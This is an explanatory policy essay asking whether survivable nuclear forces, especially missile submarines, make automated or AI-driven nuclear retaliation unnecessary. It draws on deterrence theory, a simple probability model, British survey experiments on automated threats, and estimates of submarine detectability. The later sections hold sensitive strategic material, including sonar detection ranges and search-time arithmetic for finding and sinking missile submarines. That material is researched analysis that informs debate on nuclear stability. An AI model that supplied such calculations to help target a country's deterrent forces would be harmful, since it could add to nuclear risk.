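# Whether survivable nuclear forces make automated retaliation unnecessary

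## What are a survivable second strike and automated retaliation?

A country with nuclear weapons deters nuclear attack largely by being able to retaliate after one. Several nuclear powers rely mainly on missile submarines (called SSBNs if nuclear-powered), which carry long-range nuclear missiles and hide at sea. Suppose a surprise attack has destroyed such a country's capital and killed its head of government, but one of its submarines is on patrol, undamaged, with its missiles ready. The decision whether to fire might fall to a surviving minister, an officer with orders written years earlier, or a computer that has registered the explosions. The dispute over automated retaliation is about whether the computer is worth having if the country already has the submarine.

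American planners had instructions for roughly this case in the 1960s. *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* (Feaver and Geers, 2017) describes a declassified plan, Project Furtherance, which provided for nuclear retaliation if the president "has been killed or cannot be found".

### Striking second

A first strike is an attack meant to destroy the other side's nuclear forces before it can use them. A second strike is nuclear retaliation by forces that survived a first strike. Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the American research institute RAND, based his influential essay *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958) on this distinction. He was arguing against the belief, common at the time, that a few hydrogen bombs would deter anybody. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that ten bombs and ten obsolete bombers would make aggression foolish even for an enemy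 with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied that the ten bombs would probably never reach their targets. Even if the bombers stood at ten separate sites in very strong shelters, each would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving the attack aimed at it.

A nuclear force is survivable if enough of it would escape a first strike to do damage the attacker would not accept. Survivability therefore depends partly on how much damage the attacker would tolerate. Wohlstetter thought that a modest civil defence programme might keep the damage from ten delivered bombs within limits a government could tolerate. Against such a government, a force with ten surviving bombs would not be survivable.

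Survival was only one of six hurdles Wohlstetter listed for a retaliatory force. The force has to run affordably in peacetime, without disastrous accidents or false alarms. It has to survive the attack. Somebody has to "make and communicate the decision to retaliate". The weapons then have to reach enemy territory, get past its defences and destroy their targets in spite of shelters and evacuation. Automated retaliation is a proposal about the third hurdle, the decision. The threat to that decision is decapitation, an attack that kills or cuts off those with authority to order nuclear use, and it can succeed without damaging any weapons. RAND's *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, a memorandum on general strategy, concluded that the control system must itself be able to survive the attack it is meant to deter.

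How much time the decision can take depends on where the weapons are.

Missiles in land silos sit at fixed points that an enemy can map in peacetime. They can survive through thick concrete and large numbers, or they can be launched before the enemy's warheads arrive. Launch on warning, which many American writers call "launch under attack", means firing after sensors detect an attack but before it lands. The alternative is to ride out the attack and decide whether to retaliate after it has landed. Launch on warning saves the missiles but leaves very little time to decide. Hruby and Miller (2021), in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, put the time available in an attack by intercontinental missiles at about 15 minutes. Missiles launched on a false warning cannot be recalled.

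The United States has long kept its silo-based Minuteman missiles ready for launch on warning. The National Security Archive (2019), which publishes declassified US documents, recounts that William Odom, a White House military adviser in the late 1970s, recommended removing the option from the US war plan. As a presidential candidate, George W. Bush warned that keeping so many weapons on high alert might create unacceptable risks of accidental or unauthorized launch. The silos also may not need to launch on warning. An article in the defence outlet War on the Rocks cites an analysis in which the United States, after riding out a Russian first strike, would have more warheads for each remaining target than before, because many American silos would survive and many Russian silos would have already fired and no longer be worth hitting.

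Bombers are easy to destroy on the ground, so they need enough warning to take off, or else some of them must always be in the air, which is expensive. Wohlstetter worked out from congressional hearings that the average American bomber flew 31 hours a month, about four per cent of the time, and this included bombers with no bombs on board. Many people in the 1950s believed that a third of the force was in the air at any moment. Unlike missiles, bombers allow a government to send them up on a doubtful warning and order them home an hour later.

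A missile submarine survives by staying hidden. It needs no warning, and its crew gains nothing by firing quickly, so a country with submarines at sea can wait out an attack and find out what has happened before it retaliates. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, counts submerged missile submarines and mobile land launchers as the forces most likely to survive. But a submarine depends more than a silo does on avoiding detection, and it is harder to get orders to it through the sea. Safe submarines remove the pressure to launch their missiles before they are destroyed, but they don't protect people ashore, and a president in a targeted capital may still have only minutes to live.

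### Always and never

The central difficulty of controlling nuclear weapons is usually called the always/never problem, a term from the political scientist Peter Feaver. States need their weapons always to be usable when they want them and never to be used otherwise (Institute for Security and Technology, 2020). Military writers call the first requirement positive control and the second negative control. The command system, called NC3 in US texts, must meet both. It consists of the people, sensors and communications a state uses to order its nuclear weapons to fire or to hold them back.

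Measures that serve one requirement tend to undermine the other. Coded locks, or permissive action links, stop a crew from arming a weapon without a code from above. They protect well against a rogue officer, but they would also prevent retaliation if the only people with the code died in the first minutes of a war. If the state gives a general the means to fire after the capital is destroyed, that general must hold everything a valid order requires. As Feaver and Geers point out, the general could then also send an invalid order that looked genuine to everybody further down the chain. They add a third requirement, that elected civilians should have tighter control over nuclear weapons than over any others, which makes the compromise harder still.

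*On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study of the American command system for the Federation of American Scientists, describes the same tension as one between fail-safe arrangements, which prevent accidental or unauthorized use, and fail-deadly ones, which guarantee retaliation even if an attack has destroyed the national leadership and its command posts. Automated retaliation is the purest fail-deadly design, because silence from the capital can count as a reason to fire. Removing the human decision-maker fixes a weakness on the "always" side, since that person might be dead, out of contact or unwilling to fire. But it also removes someone who might have looked at the evidence and concluded that no attack had happened.

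### Who decides, and when

Between a president's order and a machine's there are several intermediate arrangements, and arguments about automation often go wrong by running them together. From most to least human control at the moment of firing:

- A leader decides at the time. This is the standard American arrangement, in which the president alone can order nuclear use.
- A leader decides during the attack what should happen if it proves fatal. James Winnefeld, a retired US admiral, has proposed a version called "decide under attack". The president would choose a response while missiles seemed to be in flight, and forces would carry it out only after confirming several nuclear explosions and waiting some hours.
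- An officer decides, under predelegation: authority to fire, given in advance to named officers for use if leaders are dead or cannot be reached. Instructions that President Eisenhower approved in 1957 let American forces use nuclear weapons in set circumstances when there was no time for a presidential decision.
- A machine passes authority to an officer, who then decides. On most accounts the Soviet system Perimeter worked like this.
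- A machine gives the order.

Only the last of these is automated retaliation in the strict sense. Once switched on, such a system orders a nuclear strike when its sensor readings meet set conditions, with no further human decision. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, define automated nuclear launch in nearly the same way. They also note that people must still design the system and turn it on, and that the design may or may not let someone override it.

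Predelegation passes the decision down the hierarchy to an officer who is still alive after the attack, whereas automation leaves it to the people who wrote the launch conditions beforehand, who cannot know what the actual attack will look like. Project Furtherance illustrates how instructions written in advance can go wrong. It provided for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China. In October 1968 President Johnson's advisers recommended changing it so that the response could be limited to either country, and so that a conventional attack would not bring a nuclear reply. Under the older instructions, an officer might have been unwilling to destroy a country that had done nothing, but an automated system following the same rules would have attacked both.

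Discussions of military AI often classify systems by the human's role. A human "in the loop" makes the final decision, a human "on the loop" supervises and can intervene, and a human "out of the loop" does neither. These terms are useful but coarse, because "in the loop" covers both a president with a full staff and a duty officer in a bunker who may know little except what the machine reports. Automated retaliation does not require AI in the modern sense. Fixed rules, seismic and radiation sensors, and a check on whether headquarters is still answering would be enough.

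Much of a command system can be automated without automating retaliation. Hruby and Miller separate four uses of AI in command systems. They judge the risks to be manageable when AI keeps communications working or helps leaders compare options, and find its use in detecting attacks mixed. They advise states to avoid the fourth use, launching in retaliation. Message handling is the clearest example of automation that leaves the decision to people. In the American emergency message system, as Horowitz describes it in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), a person had to start the process, and the system then carried the launch order automatically to commanders in the field.

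American policy sets the same limit. Hays quotes a 2025 statement by US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces, that it will use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making" while keeping a human in the loop for every action critical to a president's decision on nuclear use. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. In September 2025, Shanahan reported seeing no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its formal procedures for deciding on nuclear use.

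Automated warning differs from automated retaliation because an officer can still refuse to approve a launch, but in practice the distinction can become less clear. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgment, is strongest when people are short of time and information, as they would be during a nuclear warning. If an officer approves whatever the warning system reports, the decision is effectively automatic, which is a good reason to be careful with automated warning.

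### The argument in premises

The case that survivable forces make automated retaliation unnecessary runs as follows:

1. To deter a nuclear attack, retaliation has to be likely enough that the attacker expects to lose by attacking.
2. Survivable forces, above all missile submarines at sea, make retaliation that likely.
3. Automating the decision to retaliate therefore adds little deterrence.
4. Automating it adds some risk of a false launch, a nuclear strike ordered in answer to an attack that has not happened.
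5. So automated retaliation is not worth having.

Premise 1 requires retaliation to be "likely enough", which is less than certain. The risk of losing dozens of cities may deter an attacker even if the loss isn't certain. If so, the last few percentage points of certainty that a machine would supply add very little deterrence. It is unclear how likely retaliation must be to deter an attack, and the answer may differ between a calm adversary and one who expects to be attacked anyway.

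The argument depends mostly on premise 2. By definition, a survivable force guarantees only that weapons survive. Retaliation by human decision also requires that someone with authority survives, that this person chooses to fire, and that the order gets through. The premise is true only if the command system is good enough to meet these other conditions.

Horowitz makes a related argument. He expects that the more confidence a state has in its second strike, the less willing it will be to run risks with AI in its nuclear forces. That fits premises 2 and 3, but Horowitz says the evidence for any such forecast is still thin. A confident government could also be wrong about its own command system.

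Premise 4 rests on the point that a machine that can fire without permission can fire by mistake. For this reason, Hruby and Miller rate automated retaliatory launch as the riskiest use of AI in a command system. They cite the risk researcher Anthony Barrett's suggestion that even Perimeter might register a meteorite strike as a nuclear explosion. The premise leaves open how large the risk is, and it could be small in any one year for a system that runs only during severe crises.

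This matters for the last step, because 5 does not follow logically from 3 and 4. A small gain in deterrence could outweigh a smaller risk of false launch, since a failure of deterrence would also mean nuclear war. The conclusion depends on comparing the two, and both are hard to estimate. Critics mostly attack premises 2 and 3. Against premise 2, they argue that decapitation, hypersonic missiles or cyberattacks could leave the submarines intact but nobody able to order them to fire. Against premise 3, they argue that a machine makes a threat believable even when a person might not carry it out.

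## What does automation add to the threat to retaliate?

The main objection to premise 3 is that survivable weapons deter nobody if the leaders who survive an attack would be unwilling to fire them. A surviving minister might see no point in killing tens of millions of people in the attacker's country, and an attacker who expected that reaction would have little reason to fear the country's submarines. A machine would order retaliation whatever the minister thought, so an attacker who knew about the machine would have to take retaliation into account.

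### Threats that are costly to carry out

*The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968), the text of a 1959 lecture, treats threats as a game between two players. The target can comply or resist, and the threatener can then accept the result or punish. Punishing usually harms the threatener too, so the threat starts out implausible. Nuclear deterrence is an extreme case. A country threatens to retaliate in order to prevent an attack, but once the attack has happened there may be nothing left to prevent. Retaliating might even bring a further attack on whatever survived.

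The economist Thomas Schelling suggested in the 1960s that a country could make such a threat believable through commitment, which means visibly giving up the option of backing down. Schwartz and Horowitz explain this with Schelling's version of the game of chicken, where two cars drive at each other and the first driver to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the car can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. Automated retaliation would be a commitment of this kind because it would deter by taking the choice of whether to retaliate away from the country's own leaders.

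Schelling also described threats that leave something to chance. In his example, two mountain climbers are roped together, and one wants something from the other. A threat to jump isn't believable, since both would die. But the climber can move closer to the edge, where a slip is more likely, and the other may give in even though neither would choose to fall. Schelling took the danger of accidents seriously too, and complained in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960) that analysts had left the subject of accidental war to novelists.

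If deterrence requires commitment, automation can commit a country to retaliation more firmly than any person can. But if a moderate risk of disaster is enough to deter, an attacker already faces that risk without automation whenever armed submarines are at sea and nobody can predict what the survivors ashore will do.

### Kahn's doomsday machine

In a 1960 book, Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at RAND, imagined the most extreme form of commitment to retaliate. The passage, which Air Force Magazine reprinted as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014), describes a hypothetical device, costing perhaps $10 billion, whose only function is to destroy all human life. It would sit thousands of feet underground, connected to a computer and to hundreds of sensors across the United States. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the country, the computer would set it off.

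Kahn did not want anyone to build a doomsday machine. He used the example to show what was wrong with the common belief that any nuclear war would be automatic and total. A Hudson Institute summary of his book lists six qualities that Kahn wanted in a deterrent: it should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents, and controllable. The doomsday machine is frightening and inexorable, and Kahn called it the "ideal" deterrent against a direct attack, coding errors aside. But he thought one also had to ask what happens if deterrence fails, and in that case the machine "kills too many people and kills them too automatically".

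Kahn also expected the machine to provoke the Soviet Union. In one variant, the computer would punish a published list of Soviet offences, and Kahn predicted that the Soviet Union would rush to build a machine with its own list. The two lists would almost certainly conflict, since the first item on each would probably be a ban on the opponent having a doomsday machine. Kahn believed that most decision-makers would rather surrender, or live with a large risk of surprise attack, than buy one. Morality and revulsion aside, Kahn's main reason was that both superpowers already had too much to lose. That reason would be weaker for a government losing a war.

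Part of the case against the doomsday machine concerns its destructive power, so it does not apply to automated retaliation with ordinary missiles. Kahn thought the machine unacceptable even with the computer removed and leaders in full control, because no country would spend billions to give a few individuals the power to end human life. A better comparison is what Kahn called the Homicide Pact Machine, under which a failure of deterrence automatically leads each side to destroy the other. Kahn found many of the same drawbacks there, in milder form. The objection about failure still applies in full, because once such a system has started, nobody can limit the killing or stop it.

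### Would a survivor fire?

In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, the moral philosopher Kavka (1978) imagined a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by really intending to retaliate, because spies or leaks would expose a bluff. If the attack came anyway, the nation would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate, since doing so would kill many millions of innocent people and might produce enough fallout to destroy the human race.

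Three strange conclusions follow. It is right to intend to retaliate, because the intention prevents the attack, even though retaliating would be wrong. But a rational and morally good leader cannot form this intention, because they know the reasons against retaliating are conclusive. So such a leader ought to try to become a worse person, one who cares more about revenge than about innocent lives.

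A machine could make the threat to retaliate believable while letting the leader stay good, in a way. Kavka observes that a defender whose threats nobody believes can pass control to a "retaliation-agent", and gives two examples from the strategic literature, people known to be eager to punish the offence and machines programmed to retaliate. Kavka adds a third, the defender's own future self, suitably corrupted. A leader who uses a machine does not need to be corrupted, but whoever switches it on still accepts a risk of exactly the killing that Kavka's good leader would refuse to order.

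Kavka expected real governments to face this problem rarely, because bluffing would usually work, but he allowed that the nuclear balance might be a real case if strategists were right that only a sincere intention deters. The philosopher David Lewis (1984), in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, accepted Kavka's logic but denied that it described American deterrence. The paradox requires a commander who knows that retaliation would be useless, and Lewis argued that no commander could know this. After a large attack, the commander would know that many bombs had exploded and roughly where some of them fell, but not how much of the country was left, which way the fallout was blowing, or whether the worst of the attack was over. A counterattack might destroy missiles the enemy had not yet fired or stop the war, but it might also achieve nothing or provoke a further attack. Lewis thought that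 in such uncertainty a decent commander might well be right to fire.

If so, an attacker can't count on the survivors being too humane to retaliate. Lewis also thought that a threat to retaliate only where it would do some good was frightening enough, since even a strike confined to the enemy's remaining missiles would destroy far more than missiles. Deterrence therefore didn't need people who would launch whether or not it was right, as an automated system is designed to do. Lewis called such people a danger to mankind and wanted them removed from their posts at once.

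Lewis was writing about the United States and the Soviet Union in 1984, however, when he said deterrence was easy "given an arsenal like ours and an enemy like ours". A country with a few dozen warheads could not expect to disarm a superpower by striking back. Its survivors would therefore have less reason to fire, which would give its enemies more reason to doubt that they would.

### How small a chance is enough?

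McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, argued that nuclear weapons deter largely by existing, which he called existential deterrence. According to the summary of his argument in *What Deters?* (Barnett, 2001), an attacker has to worry about whether its own weapons will work, how accurate they are, how many enemy weapons will survive, and whether the enemy will launch on warning. No attacker can be confident of destroying every enemy weapon, and the prospect of even a small number of nuclear explosions at home is enough to deter. On this view, a government doesn't need to prove that it would certainly retaliate, because an attacker would have to be nearly certain that it wouldn't before striking.

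Barnett, a professor at the US Naval War College, shared Wohlstetter's doubt that a handful of explosions would deter every government. Germany and Japan fought on through devastating bombing in the Second World War. Under the Treaty of Brest-Litovsk in 1918, the new Soviet state gave up 34 per cent of its population and 54 per cent of its industry. These examples are weaker than they look, because they show governments enduring losses in wars already under way, not starting wars in which they expected such losses. But Barnett is right that nobody has measured how much destruction it takes to deter a government, and that American planners can't find out by asking what would deter Americans.

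Even if the objection is correct, it gives little support to automation, because having a machine give the order would not make the missiles do more damage. If an enemy can tolerate ten explosions, the remedy is to be able to cause more than ten, which is why Barnett wanted deterrent forces to be numerous and ready for use.

### The four links

Some invented numbers make it easier to see what a machine could change. Let p be the chance that a nuclear attack brings retaliation. With a human decision:

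p = S × A × T × W

S is the chance that enough weapons survive, A that someone with authority survives, T that the order gets through, and W that the person with authority decides to fire. Multiplying them assumes that the four events are independent.

An automated system replaces A × W with D, the chance that the machine detects a real attack and issues the order, so p = S × D × T. S and T don't change, because automated retaliation also requires surviving missiles and a way to send them the order.

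Suppose an attacker gains G if there is no retaliation and loses L if there is. If the probability of retaliation is p, the expected value of attacking, compared with doing nothing, is (1 − p) × G − p × L. The threat deters a calculating attacker when this value is negative, which happens when p is greater than G/(G + L). If losing many of its own cities would be 50 times as bad for the attacker as victory would be good, then L = 50G and the threshold is 1/51, or about 2 per cent.

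In the baseline case, S is 0.95, and A, T and W are each 0.9. In the other three cases, one link drops to 0.02 and the rest stay at the baseline. D is 0.95 throughout.

| Case | Human decision | Automated | Above the 2% threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 69% | 81% | Both |
| Weapons lost (S = 0.02) | 1.5% | 1.7% | Neither |
| Authority lost (A = 0.02) | 1.5% | 81% | Automated only |
| Communications lost (T = 0.02) | 1.5% | 1.8% | Neither |

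In the baseline case, automation raises the probability of retaliation from 69 to 81 per cent, but 69 per cent is already about 35 times the threshold for deterring an attack. The increase would matter only to an attacker whose threshold lay between those two figures. Such an attacker would have to believe it would lose less than half as much from nuclear retaliation as it would gain from the attack.

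Automation preserves the threat to retaliate only if an attack removes the people with authority to order retaliation but leaves the weapons and transmitters working. An automated system can't retaliate if the weapons are destroyed, and its orders won't reach submarines if communications are down. The best argument for automation is therefore the risk of decapitation, an attack that eliminates a country's leadership.

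These results don't depend much on the exact baseline. If each of the four links held with a probability of only 38 per cent, p would still be slightly above 2 per cent. The results depend more on L. If L is only five times G, the threshold rises to 17 per cent, but p for the baseline human arrangement is still well above that.

### Weak will, shared failures and bad estimates

Setting W to 0.02 has the same effect as setting A to 0.02. The chance of retaliation is 1.5 per cent by human decision and 81 per cent with a machine. Automation would therefore also preserve deterrence for a country whose survivors would almost certainly refuse to fire. But with the other links at the baseline, W has to fall below about 2.5 per cent before the threat of human retaliation stops deterring. The attacker would need to be sure that people whose cities had just burned would hold back at least 39 times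 out of 40. Lewis's argument and common experience of anger both make that hard to believe.

A machine built to ensure retaliation even if leaders were unwilling would have to be impossible to stop, because leaders who thought retaliation pointless would use any override. A machine built to retaliate after the leaders have been killed can have an override without weakening deterrence much, since the people who might use it to call off retaliation would be dead. The design with an override is safer, but it helps only against an attack that kills the leaders.

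The links are not really independent, either. An attack on a capital may kill the leaders and destroy the transmitters together. If A and T always hold or fail together, each with a chance of 0.9, the human figure in the baseline case rises to 77 per cent, because the two can no longer fail separately, and automation adds only 4 points. If the attack is so effective that both drop to 0.02, the figures are 1.7 per cent by human decision and 1.8 per cent automated, so automation adds almost nothing. An engineer could raise T by giving the machine a protected transmitter of its own. But a surviving officer could use the same transmitter, so the benefit would not depend on automating the decision.

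The attack could also reduce D by destroying the sensors or cutting their connection to the computer. Designers could guard against this by letting the machine fire on weaker evidence, but that would lead to more false launches.

Deterrence depends on the attacker's own estimate of p, which may be badly wrong. An attacker that wrongly believes it has located every submarine sets S near zero, and automation doesn't correct that mistake. Automation can correct only mistakes about people, such as a belief that the other side's leaders are cowards or that one strike would kill them all. Even then, the attacker has to know about the automated system and believe it would work.

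The baseline gain of 12 points might matter when the attacker is frightened, because a frightened attacker is harder to deter than a calm one. Suppose a government in a crisis thinks there is a probability q that it will suffer the loss L even if it does nothing, because the other side is about to strike. The threshold then becomes (G + qL)/(G + L). With L still at 50G and q at one half, that is 51 per cent, which the human arrangement exceeds. If q is between about 69 and 81 per cent, only the automated threat deters. The 12 points would therefore prevent a war in some crises, but in those crises one side already thinks an attack on it is much more likely than not. Fear of a false launch by the other side's machine could help cause such crises.

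### An experiment on members of Parliament

Evidence on how people react to an automated nuclear threat is scarce, because no government is known to have made one openly. Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea with survey experiments in Britain. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and President Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against the Russian forces there. Respondents first read a vague warning, then an explicit one that Russia would immediately launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or another European country if NATO used those weapons. Putin keeps the final decision in the ordinary version, while in the automated version an AI system launches the weapon if Russian sensors detect the NATO strike. Respondents estimated how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon if NATO struck, and said whether they would support the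 strike.

The researchers ran the experiment three times:

- In September 2023, 800 members of the public each saw one of the two explicit threats. The automated threat raised their average estimate of the chance of nuclear use by 12.3 percentage points. The share strongly opposed to crossing Russia's line was 20 per cent, against 10.9 per cent for the ordinary threat.
- In February 2024, about 1,060 other members of the public saw milder wording, which no longer spelled out that a computer would make the final decision. The automated threat was still more believable, but the difference in willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.
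- In October 2024, 117 members of Parliament saw both explicit threats in random order, with the milder wording. They were about 9 points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated. Yet they found it no more believable: their average estimate of the chance of nuclear use was 39.1 per cent, against 38.5 per cent for the ordinary threat.

In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, a later summary of the work, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) put the effect on the public's belief at over 13 points and called the changes "meaningful but modest".

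The result for MPs is odd, because the theory holds that automation works by making the threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, and so more anxious to avoid the worst case. Or MPs may have thought an unprecedented machine would give them a better excuse for backing down. The experiment didn't test either explanation. With only 117 respondents, it could have missed a small effect on how believable they found the threat, but the measured difference was close to zero.

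More importantly, the experiment was about coercion. In its scenario, Russia threatened to use nuclear weapons first, to protect a conquest, against an alliance that could retaliate. Its leaders were alive and its command system was intact, so the only serious doubt was whether Putin would carry out the threat (W in the terms used above). Automation should help most when that is the main doubt. A government retaliating after a nuclear attack on its own cities has much less left to lose and a much stronger motive to fire. Schwartz and Horowitz accept that nuclear weapons seem to deter major nuclear attacks on a country's homeland, and the dispute they address is whether such weapons can achieve anything more. Their results give reason to worry about automated blackmail, but they don't show how much automation would add to the threat of a second strike.

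The public's answers also give reason for caution about the 2 per cent threshold. In the first survey, 56 per cent thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO defied an explicit threat, yet 45 per cent were still willing to defy it. The stakes differed from those of a surprise attack, because respondents were deciding whether to defend an ally and the threat might have meant a single weapon. It is also easier to accept such a risk in a survey than in a real crisis. Still, many people will apparently accept a risk of nuclear attack far above 2 per cent when they think the cause is good enough.

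### Proving that the machine exists

A commitment works only if the opponent knows about it. In the game of chicken, the other driver can see the steering wheel fly out of the car, but an opponent cannot see whether a computer in a bunker has authority to launch or whether its owner has switched it off. In the scenario given to the British respondents, UK and US intelligence agencies had confirmed that the system was on, so the respondents did not face this uncertainty.

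A government would struggle to prove that it had automated retaliation. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that it would not show its enemies the source code, for fear that they would find a weakness. The claim is also doubtful because leaders rarely like giving up control. And if people believed such claims, every nuclear state would have a reason to make them falsely, since a bluff would bring the benefits of automation without the danger. But recent progress in AI makes the claim technically plausible, and a government that is losing a war or distrusts its own officers might really automate retaliation. Spies and intercepted messages could supply some evidence, and a leader who announced the system publicly would have a reputation at stake.

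Schwartz and Horowitz add that an opponent can be deterred without being certain that an automated system exists. The arithmetic supports this, but it also weakens the case for building the system. Suppose an attacker is sure that its first strike would leave nobody with authority to retaliate, but that the submarines and transmitters would survive. If L is 50G, a 3 per cent suspicion that an automated system exists is enough to raise p above the threshold. So is a 3 per cent suspicion that some surviving officer has authority to fire. A government that worries about decapitation could therefore get most of the deterrent effect by leaving its enemies unsure about its arrangements, without the risk of an automated system launching by mistake.

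## Can missile submarines at sea be found and destroyed?

Missile submarines have little defence once an enemy has located them, so their S (the chance that enough weapons survive) depends almost entirely on whether they stay hidden.

### How a submarine hides

Light and radio waves fade quickly in seawater, but sound can travel far, so navies hunt submarines mainly by listening. Passive sonar picks up the noise of a submarine's machinery and propeller without revealing the listener's position. Active sonar sends out a sound pulse and waits for an echo. It can find a silent submarine, but the submarine can usually hear the pulse from much further away than the hunter can hear the echo, and can move away.

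*Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) gives a detailed account of how submarines hide and how navies hunt for them. To keep submarines quiet, builders insulate the machinery from the hull and captains go slowly. A Chinese naval study that Stefanick cites estimated how far away American sonar could hear Chinese submarines in the Miyako Strait, a 250 km gap in Japan's southern island chain. A sonar array towed behind a ship would hear a slow submarine from 1 to 6 km away and a fast one from as far as 49 km. A large array on the seabed would hear the slow submarine from between 5 and 63 km away. Modern submarines are so quiet that they occasionally collide, as a British and a French missile submarine did in the Atlantic in 2009.

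The ranges vary so much because conditions in the sea vary. Background noise in the deep South China Sea can change by a factor of 100 between winter and summer. Near Hainan, where China bases submarines, a small change of direction can alter how much sound is lost along the way by 20 to 30 decibels, a factor of 100 to 1,000 in intensity. Warming seas will also change how sound travels, and *Climate Change and Military Power*, a 2024 study of submarine hunting, predicts that this will affect how well submarines can hide.

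Submarines are also hard to find because they can patrol large areas. American missile submarines patrol alone in tens of millions of square kilometres of the Atlantic and Pacific. Russian and Chinese submarines are easier to hear and have to pass close to American allies to reach the open ocean, so they mostly stay in "bastions", areas near home that their own aircraft, ships, mines and seabed sensors can protect. Stefanick estimates that the Russian and Chinese bastions cover roughly 3 million square kilometres each, more than the Mediterranean.

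### How many boats, and how many at sea

| Country | Missile submarines | Usually at sea | Load of one boat |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 14 (12 operational) | About 8–10 | 20 missiles, about 80 warheads |
| Russia | 13 (about 11 operational) | Not published | 16 missiles, about 64 warheads |
| China | 6 | One, nearly all the time | 12 missiles |
| Britain | 4 | At least one, always | Up to 16 missiles |
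| France | 4 | At least one, always | 16 missiles |
| India | At least 2 | No known continuous patrol | 4 larger or 12 smaller missiles |

The American fleet and loading figures come from the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, which lists around 1,000 warheads on the 12 operational boats. The number at sea is an unofficial estimate from the website PolicyRisk. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) assume in *Russian Nuclear Weapons, 2026* that two Russian boats are in maintenance at any time. They estimate that each of the newer Russian missiles carries four warheads, though it could carry six, which would raise one boat's load from 64 to 96.

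The Chinese patrol is recent. Kristensen and Korda (2026) report in *World nuclear forces* that US officials have privately described a Chinese submarine on near-continuous patrol that may carry nuclear warheads. China has also refitted its submarines with the longer-range JL-3 missile, which lets them reach more targets without leaving protected waters. Britain stopped publishing its numbers of deployed missiles and warheads in 2021.

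A surprise attack would probably destroy every boat in port, since satellites can locate them there and a few missiles can hit them. Britain and France would then depend on the one or two boats on patrol. In a crisis that built up over weeks, all six countries could send more boats to sea.

According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Nuclear Modernization Programs*, the U.S. Navy's Ohio-class missile submarines will reach the end of their planned lives at a rate of about one a year between 2027 and 2040. The Navy plans to replace them with at least 12 Columbia-class boats, each with 16 missile tubes. The first is about 17 months late, according to Kristensen and Korda, so the Navy may have to keep up to five Ohio-class boats in service longer. A fleet with fewer boats and fewer missiles would still carry hundreds of warheads, but an attacker would have fewer boats to find.

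### Finding, following and sinking all of them

To disarm a submarine force, an attacker has to find every boat, recognise it as a missile submarine, keep track of it, and then destroy all the boats at nearly the same time. If the sinkings are days apart, the country under attack has time to notice and respond. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) add in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that the attacker needs sensors that stay in the right waters and a fast way to share their data.

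Stefanick worked through an example for a Russian or Chinese bastion, in which ten American attack submarines search 3 million square kilometres for five missile submarines. Each attack submarine moves at 10 km an hour and hears everything within 10 km on either side, so it sweeps 200 square kilometres an hour. Together, the ten would cover the whole area in about 63 days and find all five missile submarines if those stayed still.

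But missile submarines move, and one can drift into water that a hunter has already searched. The chance of finding a given boat within t days is then roughly

P(t) = 1 − e^(−t/63)

which never quite reaches 1. It takes about 180 days for a 95 per cent chance of finding any one boat, and the chance of having found all five by then is 77 per cent. After 60 days it is about 10 per cent. These numbers flatter the hunters. Stefanick assumes perfect hearing within 10 km, no false alarms, no resistance, and advance knowledge of which part of the bastion each boat patrols. American patrol areas are about ten times as large, and the boats in them are quieter.

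An attacker that finds a submarine in the second week also has to follow it until the last one is found. Passive sonar gives the direction of a noise but not a reliable distance, so the pursuing submarine has to manoeuvre to locate its target. It can do that for a long time only if it is quieter or faster than the target.

The attacker can avoid a search by waiting outside the port and following each submarine as it leaves. James Fanell, a retired US naval intelligence officer, told Congress in 2018 that the Navy needed to do this with every Chinese missile submarine because it could not be confident of finding them once a crisis began. Defenders can respond by "delousing", which means searching the water behind their own submarine for anyone following it. The submarine can help by leading its pursuer past friendly sensors on the seabed.

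The defenders also benefit from time, because they can hunt intruders while the intruders search the bastion for missile submarines. If the defenders find intruders at rate a, and the intruders find missile submarines at rate b, the chance that the defenders succeed first is a/(a + b). If extra sensors made a three times b, that chance would be 75 per cent.

A slow campaign against missile submarines during a conventional war is more plausible than a sudden attack on all of them. The US Navy's 1986 Maritime Strategy openly called for attacking Soviet missile submarines throughout such a war. A submarine on patrol normally keeps radio silence, so its government might not learn for some time that it had been sunk. Each loss would lower S before any nuclear weapon had exploded, and a government that noticed the losses might feel pressure to use its remaining missiles before it lost them too.

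### The chance of losing every boat

Suppose an attacker has the same chance of destroying each boat at sea and the outcomes are independent, so destroying one boat does not change the chance of destroying the others. The chance of destroying all n boats is then the single-boat chance raised to the power n.

| Chance against each boat | One boat at sea | Eight boats at sea |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.4% |
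| 90% | 90% | 43% |
| 95% | 95% | 66% |
| 99.7% | 99.7% | 98% |

An attacker with an even chance of destroying each submarine would disarm a country with one on patrol half the time, and a country with eight on patrol about once in 256 attempts.

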